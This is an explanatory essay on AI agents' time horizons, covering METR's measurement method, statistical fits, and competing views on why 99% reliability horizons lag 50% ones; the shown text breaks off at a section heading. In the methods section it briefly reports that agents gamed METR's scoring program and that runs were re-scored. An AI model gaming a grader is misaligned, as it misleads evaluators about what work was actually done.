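# The gap between AI agents' 50% success horizons and the reliability that unsupervised work needs

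## What a success horizon measures and where the figures stand

An AI agent's success horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In August 2025 METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it expected GPT-5 to succeed half the time on software tasks of about that length. The 80% horizon from the same tests was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a running thread that relayed METR's report. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortened the horizon by a factor of about 5.5.

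Newer agents can complete far longer tasks, and by November 2026 the leading 50% horizon was roughly a human work week. But work whose results take effect before anyone checks them often needs a success rate of 95%, 99% or more, and METR publishes no horizon at those rates because its suite has too few tasks to measure one. How much work people can hand over unchecked depends largely on the gap between the task length an agent manages half the time and the length it manages almost always.

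An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools such as a command line, returns the results to it, and calls the model again. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, ending when the agent gives a final answer or the budget runs out. Human time is how long a skilled person takes to complete the task. An agent's success curve plots its success rate against human time, and a horizon is a point on that curve. The curve slopes downward because longer tasks are generally harder.

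### How METR arrives at a horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which used 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take humans from one minute to about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. The team wrote the other 66, single-step questions that take one to 30 seconds, so that the scale could also measure the weak models of 2019.

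The tasks range from seconds to hours. In a three-second task, the agent must identify which of four files is a shell script. In a nine-minute task, it must find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples, and an eight-hour task is to speed up a trading backtester by writing custom code for a graphics processor. A program scores every task. Each task must also be a single piece of work that can't be divided among several workers, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

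To measure how long tasks take people, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to be quick. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The original study drew on more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Of the 558 attempts on HCAST tasks, 286 succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR used an expert's value for the 29% of tasks in the later, enlarged suite that had no usable human timing.

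According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents then attempt each task in six independent runs, each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may generate. Staff choose the scaffold beforehand using a small, separate set of tasks. Afterwards, they re-score runs in which the agent gamed the scoring program.

What remains is a curve fit. METR models the log-odds of success as a straight line in the logarithm of human time, which is the same as fitting this log-logistic curve:

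S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here S(t) is the predicted success rate on a task of human time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the steepness. Setting t equal to h gives one half, as it should. To find the horizon at any other success rate q, solve for t:

t = h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/b)

For q = 80%, the fraction is 1/4, so the gap factor (the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon) is 4^(1/b). Steeper curves have smaller gap factors.

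GPT-5's two published horizons determine its whole curve. With h at 137 minutes and the 80% horizon at 25 minutes, b is about 0.81. The curve predicts a success rate of about 66% on a one-hour task and about 26% on an eight-hour one. These rates are averages over tasks of the same length, and the agent may solve some of those tasks every time and others never.

Two numbers determine the whole fitted curve, which is a weakness when the upper part of the curve is of interest. One of the paper's main authors warns, in a METR note on the work's limits, that the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. If an agent gets better at very long tasks that it used to fail, the fitted curve becomes shallower and can cross 80% at a shorter task than before, so the reported 80% horizon can fall even though the agent has improved. The same author calls the 80% horizon an afterthought, added as a robustness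 check, and recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to support one.

Nguyen and Fithian, two Berkeley statisticians, fitted such a curve to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They let difficulty vary flexibly with the time a task takes a human, using one shared shape for all the systems. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, then climbs at a fairly steady rate. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is less precise than it looks, because it falls in the range where success barely changes with task length and a small error in the success rate shifts the horizon a lot.

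They also tested a variant, first tried within METR, that uses the same slope for every system. It predicted held-out results better than METR's standard fit on all but one of 12 measures. If the variant is right, the shared slope gives every model the same gap factor, and the separate slopes in the standard fit may mostly reflect noise. That is a reason to be wary of reading much into one model's gap factor.

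### What the figure does not mean

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how long the tasks take a human. The most common mistake is to read them as time an agent spends working alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and METR doesn't report agents' times because they vary so much with the scaffold and the company serving the model.

An eight-hour horizon also doesn't translate into a share of anyone's job. The people METR times have little context for each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, so they take longer than someone who knows the work. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers to resolve issues from METR's own code. At those ratios, an issue that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer about 27 to 96 minutes. Real jobs also involve unclear goals, other people, and results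 that no program can score. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's suite even after the researchers adjusted for task length, though the trend over time was about the same for messy and clean tasks.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) provides similar evidence from another research group, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Hong tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

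The third misreading is to assume that a horizon measured on software tasks applies to all other work. METR applied the same procedure to other domains and found horizons of similar size in mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, where poor perception holds the models back. According to the note on limits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee. Sometimes task length isn't the right measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should track the hours it takes, did not predict whether OpenAI's models would succeed, and the METR author does not know why.

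### The latest readings

METR's most recent measurements date from 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than any in the earlier suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no interval for the work-week figure, but the interval could well be wide, judging by earlier models whose horizons were near the top of their task suite.

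The intervals for those earlier models are public. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The other intervals come from METR's announcement of Time Horizon 1.1, the enlarged suite of 228 tasks introduced in January 2026.

| Agent's model | Task suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Source |
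|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | original, 170 tasks | 2 h 18 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min | METR |
| GPT-5 | enlarged, 228 tasks | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | enlarged | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | enlarged | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 update | about a work week | none given | Faisal |

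GPT-5 appears twice because a model's measured horizon depends on the task suite. Its horizon rose by 55% when METR switched to the new tasks, though the model had not changed. The same switch cut the horizon of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

Less evidence supports the 80% figures for the newest models. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% ones across their 13 models, released between 2019 and 2025. At that ratio, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of eight hours. One rough check comes from Ramez Naam, an author and investor whose estimates Faisal reports. Naam used internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate 80% horizons on real tasks at those companies, and got about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave him values 33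 and 41 times higher, or about five hours and 11 hours, a range that includes the eight hours. That agreement is weak evidence that the ratio of five still holds, because both methods rely on METR's older data. If the nine- and 16-minute estimates hold up, they suggest that moving from METR's tasks to a company's everyday requests could shorten horizons more than moving from 50% to 80% does. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do less well on the tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original suite.

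Models did less well on the open-ended tasks METR added. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another task, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Even so, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

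Estimates of how fast the 50% horizon grows differ mostly because they cover different periods. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Counting only models since 2023, the enlarged suite gave a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months; press accounts of a four-month doubling in the "original" plot most likely refer to this figure. Since 2024 the doubling time was 89 days. The November update's figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the last two, so it shows neither a slowdown from the four-month pace nor a clear speed-up. The original study projected that the horizon would reach one working month, 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from a horizon of one work week and doubling every 3.6 months, an agent would reach one working month in the summer of 2027.

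### How firm the numbers are

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the task suite it then used. The suite had too few long tasks. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) had already noted that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. The enlarged suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 were eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest.

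Estimating a 50% horizon requires some tasks that the agent mostly passes and some that it mostly fails. If an agent passes nearly everything, the estimate depends on a few failed tasks and on the assumed shape of the success curve beyond them. For example, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the lower end, whereas for models in the middle of the range both ends were usually within a factor of about two of the estimate. The November update added longer tasks, but by Faisal's account most of their human times are again estimates, so the task lengths are themselves uncertain.

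ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis in late November without treating each human time as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable. Their intervals widened by 14%, and counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error alone could put Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from about five to 28 hours.

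If every human time were too long by the same factor, correcting the error would shrink the 50% and 80% horizons by that factor and leave the ratio between them, the gap factor, unchanged. An error that grew with task length would distort the gap factor by stretching or compressing one end of the curve. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the METR author who wrote the note on limits, has pointed out that most of the longer tasks lack human timings, so consistently misjudging long tasks could also distort how fast progress looked in 2025. ErnestScribbler describes a related bias: stronger professionals may have taken on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. METR's public data are not enough to determine whether this happened.

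Mistakes in fitting the curve have also changed published numbers. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in regularization, a penalty in the fit that discourages steep curves. Too heavy a penalty flattens the success curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon of an agent that passes most of the suite. METR's log records only that the mistake affected its measurements. METR first posted a horizon for Opus 4.6 on 20 February, and Cotra's figure of 12 hours for that model dates from two days after the correction, so anyone comparing it with an older quotation needs to check whether that quotation predates the correction.

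## Four views of the gap

People who accept these measurements still disagree about why the 99% horizon is so much shorter than the 50% one, and whether that matters. METR expects horizons at every success rate to grow at about the same pace, so high reliability should follow later (the delay view). The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Toby Ord trace the gap to errors that compound as a task gets longer (the compounding view). A group at Princeton University treats reliability as separate from capability and slower to improve (the separate-property view). Others think the agent's own 99% horizon matters less than it seems, because tests and reviewers can catch its failures (the system view).

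### Reliability as a delay

METR says on its results page that it expects the true horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends are very similar. In the original study, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. If two horizons grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays fixed, and the shorter one reaches any given length a fixed time after the longer one. You would then need only that ratio and the doubling time to predict when agents will complete hour-long tasks 99% of the time. The doubling time is also METR's most robust estimate, since it barely changed in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

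METR doesn't publish the ratio between the 99% and 50% horizons, but its fitted curve implies one. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as is typical, the curve puts the 99% horizon at about 1/200 of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, would then have a 99% horizon of about 12 minutes. A factor of 200 is between seven and eight doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, the 99% horizon would reach a work week a little over two years after the 50% horizon did. METR wouldn't endorse these figures as estimates because its task suite is too small to support them, as Thomas Kwa writes in a note on the work's limits (METR, 2026).

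The best evidence that the ratio stays fixed is that Nguyen and Fithian got better predictions from a slope shared by all models. A forum post, *Improved visualizations of METR time horizons paper*, took success rates from the charts in METR's paper and found similar growth at higher accuracy levels. But all of this evidence comes from METR's own tasks, few of which can distinguish an agent that succeeds 97% of the time from one that succeeds 99% of the time. The near-identical doubling times are also weaker evidence than they look, because METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve, so the match mostly shows that the curve's steepness hasn't drifted.

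Even if the delay view is right, the delay may vary. If the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes also exists at high success rates, a 99% horizon would grow slowly until it reached about two minutes, then rise quickly to half an hour. Anyone extrapolating from that rapid rise would badly overestimate the long-run pace.

One variant of the delay view would replace fixed success rates with human ones. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing agents with the rate at which people succeeded at each task, which METR also recorded. The bar would then be far below 99% on long tasks, because METR's human testers completed only about half of the hour-long ones, according to a 2025 commentary by Epoch AI. Epoch also gives good reasons not to rely on that number. Some testers lacked the expertise or got bored, and the pay scheme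 rewarded giving up early and moving on to another task. An employee who has to finish the job would probably do better.

A gap factor that grows from one generation of models to the next would count against the delay view, because the 99% horizon would then fall further and further behind the 50% horizon. So would a lapse rate that stays above 1%. The lapse rate is the share of attempts that fail even on very short, easy tasks, so an agent with a lapse rate above 1% can't reach 99% reliability at any task length and has no 99% horizon.

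### Errors that multiply

LeCun's version of the compounding argument starts from the fact that language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it. According to his slides, as reported in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, if each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. In a thread reproduced on the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun grants that training can reduce e, but he argues that models would have to stop generating text token by token to eliminate the problem.

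Halving e in LeCun's formula roughly doubles the length of task an agent can manage at any chosen success rate, including 99%. So even on his assumptions, the 99% horizon keeps growing as long as training keeps reducing e. Calling agents "doomed" therefore requires a further reason to think that e will stop falling.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. LeCun's slides state the independence assumption. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, who asked whether the process might correct itself. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes the systems people actually run, in which a separate program checks the model's output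 and errors may be recoverable. LeCun hasn't given up the wider claim. The Decoder reports that he argued against token prediction in a public debate with Adam Brown, who defended scaling.

Ord reached a similar conclusion from METR's data in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a roughly constant hazard rate, meaning that if it has not yet failed, it has the same chance of failing in each further minute of the task, measured by how long a human would take. The agent's 50% horizon is then its half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope. Ord suggested that the rate is constant because a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

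A constant failure rate would explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't be counted on to do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord says the rate is only roughly constant, and that nobody knows whether this holds outside METR's tasks.

In Ord's model, the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, or 35 minutes for an agent with a 50% horizon of a work week. He estimated that the 99% horizon lags the 50% horizon by about four years, assuming horizons double every seven months. If they double every 3.6 months, the lag is under two years. Ord's model, in which errors compound, gives a longer 99% horizon than METR's curve. With a constant hazard, an agent becomes nearly perfect on very short tasks, whereas METR's curve flattens out and predicts more failures on them.

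Ord's proposal gives the delay view a mechanism, because cutting the hazard by some factor lengthens the horizon at every success rate by that same factor. A hazard that clearly falls as tasks get longer would count against Ord, since it would mean that agents recover from mistakes or become less likely to fail once past the early steps. But, as the Forethought essay points out for METR's human data, a mixture of people with different skill levels produces a combined curve that looks like a falling hazard even if each person's hazard is constant. A mixture of easy and hard tasks of the same length could produce the same pattern for an agent.

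### Reliability as a separate property

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. They divide it into four parts:

- consistency: whether repeated runs of the same task come out the same way
- robustness: whether performance survives a reworded request, a changed data format or a broken tool
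- predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety: how much damage its failures do

Their case rests on examples where consistency matters, which an average success rate doesn't measure. Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks, so its owner can learn which tasks to give it. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task, so its owner can't rely on it for any of them. In another example, an airline's agent receives the same refund request five times and approves it three times. The customers it turns down have a grievance, and perhaps a lawsuit, whatever the agent's average success rate.

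Rabanser and colleagues found that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in their overall reliability score. They accept the objection that a good enough agent would be reliable automatically, but only if "good enough" means always right, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues expect this to last because researchers keep building harder benchmarks.

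The Princeton group's view implies less about the 99% horizon than one might expect, because the group treats reliability as distinct from a high success rate. Its measure of outcome consistency gives a full score to a task the agent fails every time, so an agent could improve its score without completing any more tasks. The view does imply that you can't infer the 99% horizon from the 50% one. It also suggests that a 99% horizon measured with one fixed wording and one fixed set of tools would be too long, because real users phrase things differently and real tools change.

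Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, attacks the 50% threshold more directly. His May 2026 post, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, responded to alarm that Claude Mythos Preview had outgrown METR's chart. He argued that the tasks looked exhausted only because the threshold was 50% success, and that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95%. He wrote that a graph based on 50% success "does not address reliable performance", and that nobody has the data to show that the curves continue at 95% or 99%. A reader commented below the post that an agent that succeeds half the time can be transformative if a person checks everything, but is a disaster if its output goes straight to a customer. The commenter puts the bar for autonomous commercial use between 95% and 99.9%, without giving a source.

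Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had already gone further in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), calling the horizon itself arbitrary. They argued that one could probably assemble two sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right. This is a fair objection to measuring difficulty in human time, but it applies equally to a 99% horizon.

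In *AI's Reliability Gap*, Arachne (2026) adds that researchers have only just begun to measure reliability and don't know how it scales. Arachne expects agents to remain unreliable, partly because steady gains in accuracy have required exponentially more computing power, but admits that no one can be confident about this. Naam (2026) argues more boldly, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. But he compares different kinds of work, not different success rates, so his comparison provides little evidence about whether the 99% horizon lags the 50% one.

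The separate-property view would be hard to defend if its measures added no information beyond an agent's accuracy. Direct measurements showing that the 99% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon would also weaken it, at least as a forecast, but they wouldn't show whether the agent could handle a reworded request. The view fits easily with compounding errors, since an agent that plans differently on each run has more ways to go wrong on a long task.

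### Reliability from the surrounding system

Customers care about the result they receive, and the agent is only one part of the system that produces it. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, purely by chance, and a perfect test rejects every bad result. Seven independent attempts will then produce at least one good result more than 99% of the time. Agents work so fast that seven attempts may still be worthwhile. Where no perfect test exists, developers can apply the same idea by having several runs vote on the answer, or by splitting a task into small steps and checking each one.

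The system view is more a way of working than a school of thought, and much of its support comes from people arguing for something else. Miranda comes closest to stating it, by insisting that a model be judged together with its checker. Rabanser and colleagues call human review a "reliability backstop" and credit it with the wide adoption of coding assistants that are far from reliable. Even Marcus thinks that much of the recent progress probably came from code interpreters, verification and other software around the model. Arachne cites Pan and colleagues' finding that 68% of agents in production ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. The essay takes this as a sign of distrust, but the finding also shows how companies get useful work out of agents they don't trust.

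On the system view, the agent's own 99% horizon can stay at a few minutes while the whole system reliably completes much longer tasks, provided that someone can easily check the results. If no one can, the surrounding system adds little. Similarly, the tasks that Kwa's note lists as needing success rates of 98% or more are both reliability-critical and hard to verify.

Splitting tasks is difficult, and METR's long tasks are designed not to divide easily. Epoch AI mocks the idea that automating every one-second task would automate the economy, because each piece depends on context from the others and it becomes hard to tell which piece caused a failure. Review also takes labour, and METR warns that halving the number of interventions an agent needs doesn't halve that labour, since the remaining failures will probably be more complex and take longer to resolve.

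If a person approves every result before it takes effect, the agent isn't unsupervised. Only automated checks can close the gap for unsupervised work, and those are easiest to build for code and mathematics. The strongest evidence against the system view would be that silent failures (failed runs that look like successes to whoever receives the result) often get past such checks, or that repeated runs fail in the same way, so more attempts wouldn't help.

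### Where the views collide

The delay view and the separate-property view disagree most sharply, over whether progress at 50% success carries over to 99%. The disagreement is partly about words, since the success rate on a fixed set of tasks could reach 99% on METR's schedule while agents still had trouble with reworded tasks. Both camps would then have been right about what they measured. The two camps are also less hostile than the online argument suggests. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton authors, called METR's November move towards more creative evaluations a welcome change, according to Newsroom America.

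The system view is compatible with any of the other three, but how much a system can improve reliability depends on why its agents fail. If failures are due to chance, another attempt may succeed. If errors compound, checks between steps are valuable because they can stop an early mistake from ruining the rest. If the agent fails certain tasks every time, neither retries nor voting will help, though a good test can keep the bad result from being delivered.

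| Question | Delay | Compounding | Separate property | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why is the 99% horizon short? | Longer tasks are harder, and 99% is a demanding threshold | One unrepaired error fails the whole task | Training has raised average success more than consistency | The figure leaves out checks around the agent |
| How long is it when the 50% horizon is 40 hours? | About 12 minutes on METR's curve | About 35 minutes on Ord's model | No one can infer it from the 50% horizon | Possibly minutes for the agent, far longer for the system where checks are good |
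| Does it grow as fast as the 50% horizon? | Yes | Yes for Ord; LeCun expects a limit without a new kind of model | Probably slower | For the system, it depends on the checks |
| Does it matter if agents repair their own errors? | Only if the habit changes the gap factor | Yes, it undercuts the argument | Somewhat; results could still vary between runs | It helps, but outside checks matter more |
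| What would count against it? | A widening gap factor, or a lapse rate above 1% | A hazard that falls with task length, after allowing for mixtures | Reliability measures that add nothing to accuracy | Frequent silent failures, or runs that all fail the same way |

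## How long the 95% and 99% horizons are

An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours might have a 99% horizon of 14 minutes, under five minutes, or 50 seconds, depending on which of three curves you use. Researchers fitted all three to METR's data, but these estimates extend the curves into a range where METR has few tasks and few failures.

### One agent, three curves

On METR's log-logistic curve, with 50% horizon h and steepness b, the horizon at success rate p is, as before,

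t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/b)

Ord's constant-hazard curve needs only h. Each further h hours of human time halve the agent's chance of success, so its chance of completing a task of length t is one half raised to the power t/h. Setting that chance equal to p and solving for t gives

t = h × log2(1/p)

where log2 is the logarithm to base 2. At p = 99% the logarithm is about 0.0145, or 1/69, which is where Ord's ratio of 1/70 comes from. Each further nine divides the horizon by about ten, so the 99.9% horizon is roughly 1/700 of the 50% horizon.

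The Weibull curve lets the hazard change with task length. Its success rate is one half raised to the power (t/h)^k, so

t = h × (log2(1/p))^(1/k)

With a shape k of 1, this is Ord's curve. With k below 1, the hazard falls as tasks get longer. At k = 0.6, for example, it is about 24% lower at twice the length. For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard makes the 99% horizon shorter, because more of the risk comes early and agents fail short tasks more often.

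The table applies the formulas to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest METR considered measurable before its November update. The log-logistic column assumes that the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, which is typical of METR's models and makes b about 0.86.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h |
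| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 12 min | 2 h 25 min |
| 95% | 1 h 11 min | 31 min | 13 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 4.6 min | 50 s |
| 99.9% | 83 s | 19 s | 1 s |

Every entry scales with the 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon is about two minutes on the Weibull curve, 12 minutes on the log-logistic curve and 35 minutes on Ord's.

The longest estimate is about twice the shortest at 80%, but 17 times the shortest at 99%. The curves' predicted failure rates are still close in absolute terms, at about 4, 11 and 29 failures per 1,000 attempts on a five-minute task. Success rates change so slowly with task length at the top of the curve that a difference of one or two failures per hundred attempts changes the 99% horizon a lot.

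### Small errors at 80% become large ones at 99%

On the log-logistic curve, the gap factor is 4^(1/b) at 80% and 99^(1/b) at 99%. Since 99 is about 4 to the power 3.3, the 99% gap factor is the 80% gap factor raised to the power 3.3. Gap factors of 4, 5 and 6 at 80% therefore correspond to gap factors of 99, 207 and about 380 at 99%.

Published estimates of the 99% horizon appear to conflict because they start from models with different ratios between their 80% and 50% horizons. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the 99% horizon was about 100 times shorter than the 50% horizon, while a typical model measured by METR implies a factor of 200. Both figures use the same curve, but Epoch started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon. For most models METR has measured, the ratio is nearer a fifth. GPT-5's 80% horizon on the original suite was about 5.5 times shorter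 than its 50% horizon, which implies a 99% horizon about 280 times shorter, or just under 30 seconds.

A 10% error in the 80% gap factor changes the 99% gap factor by 37%, and a twofold error changes it tenfold. Errors of that size are realistic. The statistician Alexander Barry refitted the curves under various assumptions in a March 2026 note for METR. The table shows some of his results for Claude Opus 4.6. The 50% and 80% horizons are taken from the note or calculated from the percentage changes it gives, and the 99% horizons are calculated with the formulas above.

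| Fit for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic, own slope (METR's standard) | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | about 20 s |
| The same, corrected for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | about 70 s |
| Log-logistic, one slope for all models | 8 h 21 min | 1 h 36 min | about 2 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min | about 8 s |

All four rows use the same runs by the same model. The longest 80% horizon is only about 40% longer than the shortest, but the 99% horizons range from eight seconds to two minutes.

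The noise correction accounts for errors in METR's human times. Barry estimated that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. Some tasks that METR lists as short are therefore long. When an agent fails one of those, it looks like a failure on an easy task, which flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon. Barry estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons moved, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The note stresses that this method is very uncertain, but the direction of the correction makes sense. Noise in the human times probably also makes extrapolated 99% horizons too short.

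The best-supported single figure for Opus 4.6 is the two minutes from the shared slope. Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time and used each fitted curve to predict the results on it. The shared slope predicted best on both measures. But those measures cover the whole suite, so a curve can score best on them and still be wrong about success rates of 99% and above.

### Ord's half-life and its retraction

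In the 2025 half-life essay, Ord drew constant-hazard curves over METR's published charts for six agents. These curves fitted some agents better than METR's log-logistic curves and others worse. Overall they fitted about as well, though Ord ran no formal comparison. Ord preferred the constant hazard because it was simpler, with one parameter to fit instead of two. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord thought was close enough given the noise.

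The difference between 0.32 and 0.25 matters more at higher success rates. A Weibull curve through the same two horizons has a k of about 0.83 and gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 99% horizon of 21 seconds, compared with 51 seconds under a constant hazard.

A constant hazard rate fits human results even less well than it fits those of AI agents. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, their success rate would have been below 1% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord pointed out this discrepancy at the time. It could be because the testers varied in ability, or because people are better at correcting earlier failures.

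In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with Weibull curves and found a shape parameter, k, below 1 for every model. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton's estimates of k were between 0.6 and 0.9 for state-of-the-art models and about 0.37 for people. On 4 February, Ord withdrew the earlier hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, writing that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life".

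Ord changed his mind because the Weibull parameter k came out significantly below 1 for every model. If the true value were 1, noise should have put some of the estimates above it. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because the Weibull curve includes the constant hazard as a special case and so can never fit worse.

The retraction means that agents do better than Ord's model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. The 99% horizon is therefore shorter than the 1/70 of the 50% horizon that his model gives. With k at 0.6, the 50% horizon is about 1,160 times as long as the 99% horizon, a gap of just over ten doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about three years after the 50% horizon did, if that ratio stayed fixed. Ord's original model gives less than two years.

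#### Which value of k?

Ord describes the estimates of k as clustered around 0.6, the bottom of the range that Zhao reports. Raising k from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the 99% horizon about ten times longer. For the agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 99% horizon rises from 50 seconds to 8.7 minutes, which is longer than the log-logistic estimate. The Weibull curve gives this agent a shorter 99% horizon than the log-logistic curve only when k is below about 0.79.

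METR's 50% horizons are typically five times as long as its 80% horizons. A Weibull curve with that gap has a k of about 0.70 and a 99% horizon of two minutes 21 seconds. Barry's Weibull horizons for Opus 4.6, however, imply a k of about 0.5. Individual estimates are noisy, as Ord found with Claude Opus 4.5. It had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% one, so Ord was "quite sure" that its k would be low, like a person's. Ord was puzzled when the estimate came out close to those of other agents.

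#### The factor of 20

Ord also says that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is 1/20 as long as the log-logistic's. In the worked example, though, the Weibull horizon is 50 seconds, about 1/6 of the log-logistic's 4.6 minutes. If the Weibull curve has to match the log-logistic at 80% as well as at 50%, its 99% horizon is about 1/2 as long as the log-logistic's.

These numbers are compatible because the ratio depends on which two fitted curves are compared. If k is 0.6, a ratio of 1/20 requires a steeper log-logistic curve than the one in the example, with an 80% gap factor of about 3.4. Ord doesn't give the parameters behind the 1/20 ratio. The ratio shows how far apart two plausible fits can be, but it isn't a general conversion from one curve to the other.

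#### The data can't choose between the curves

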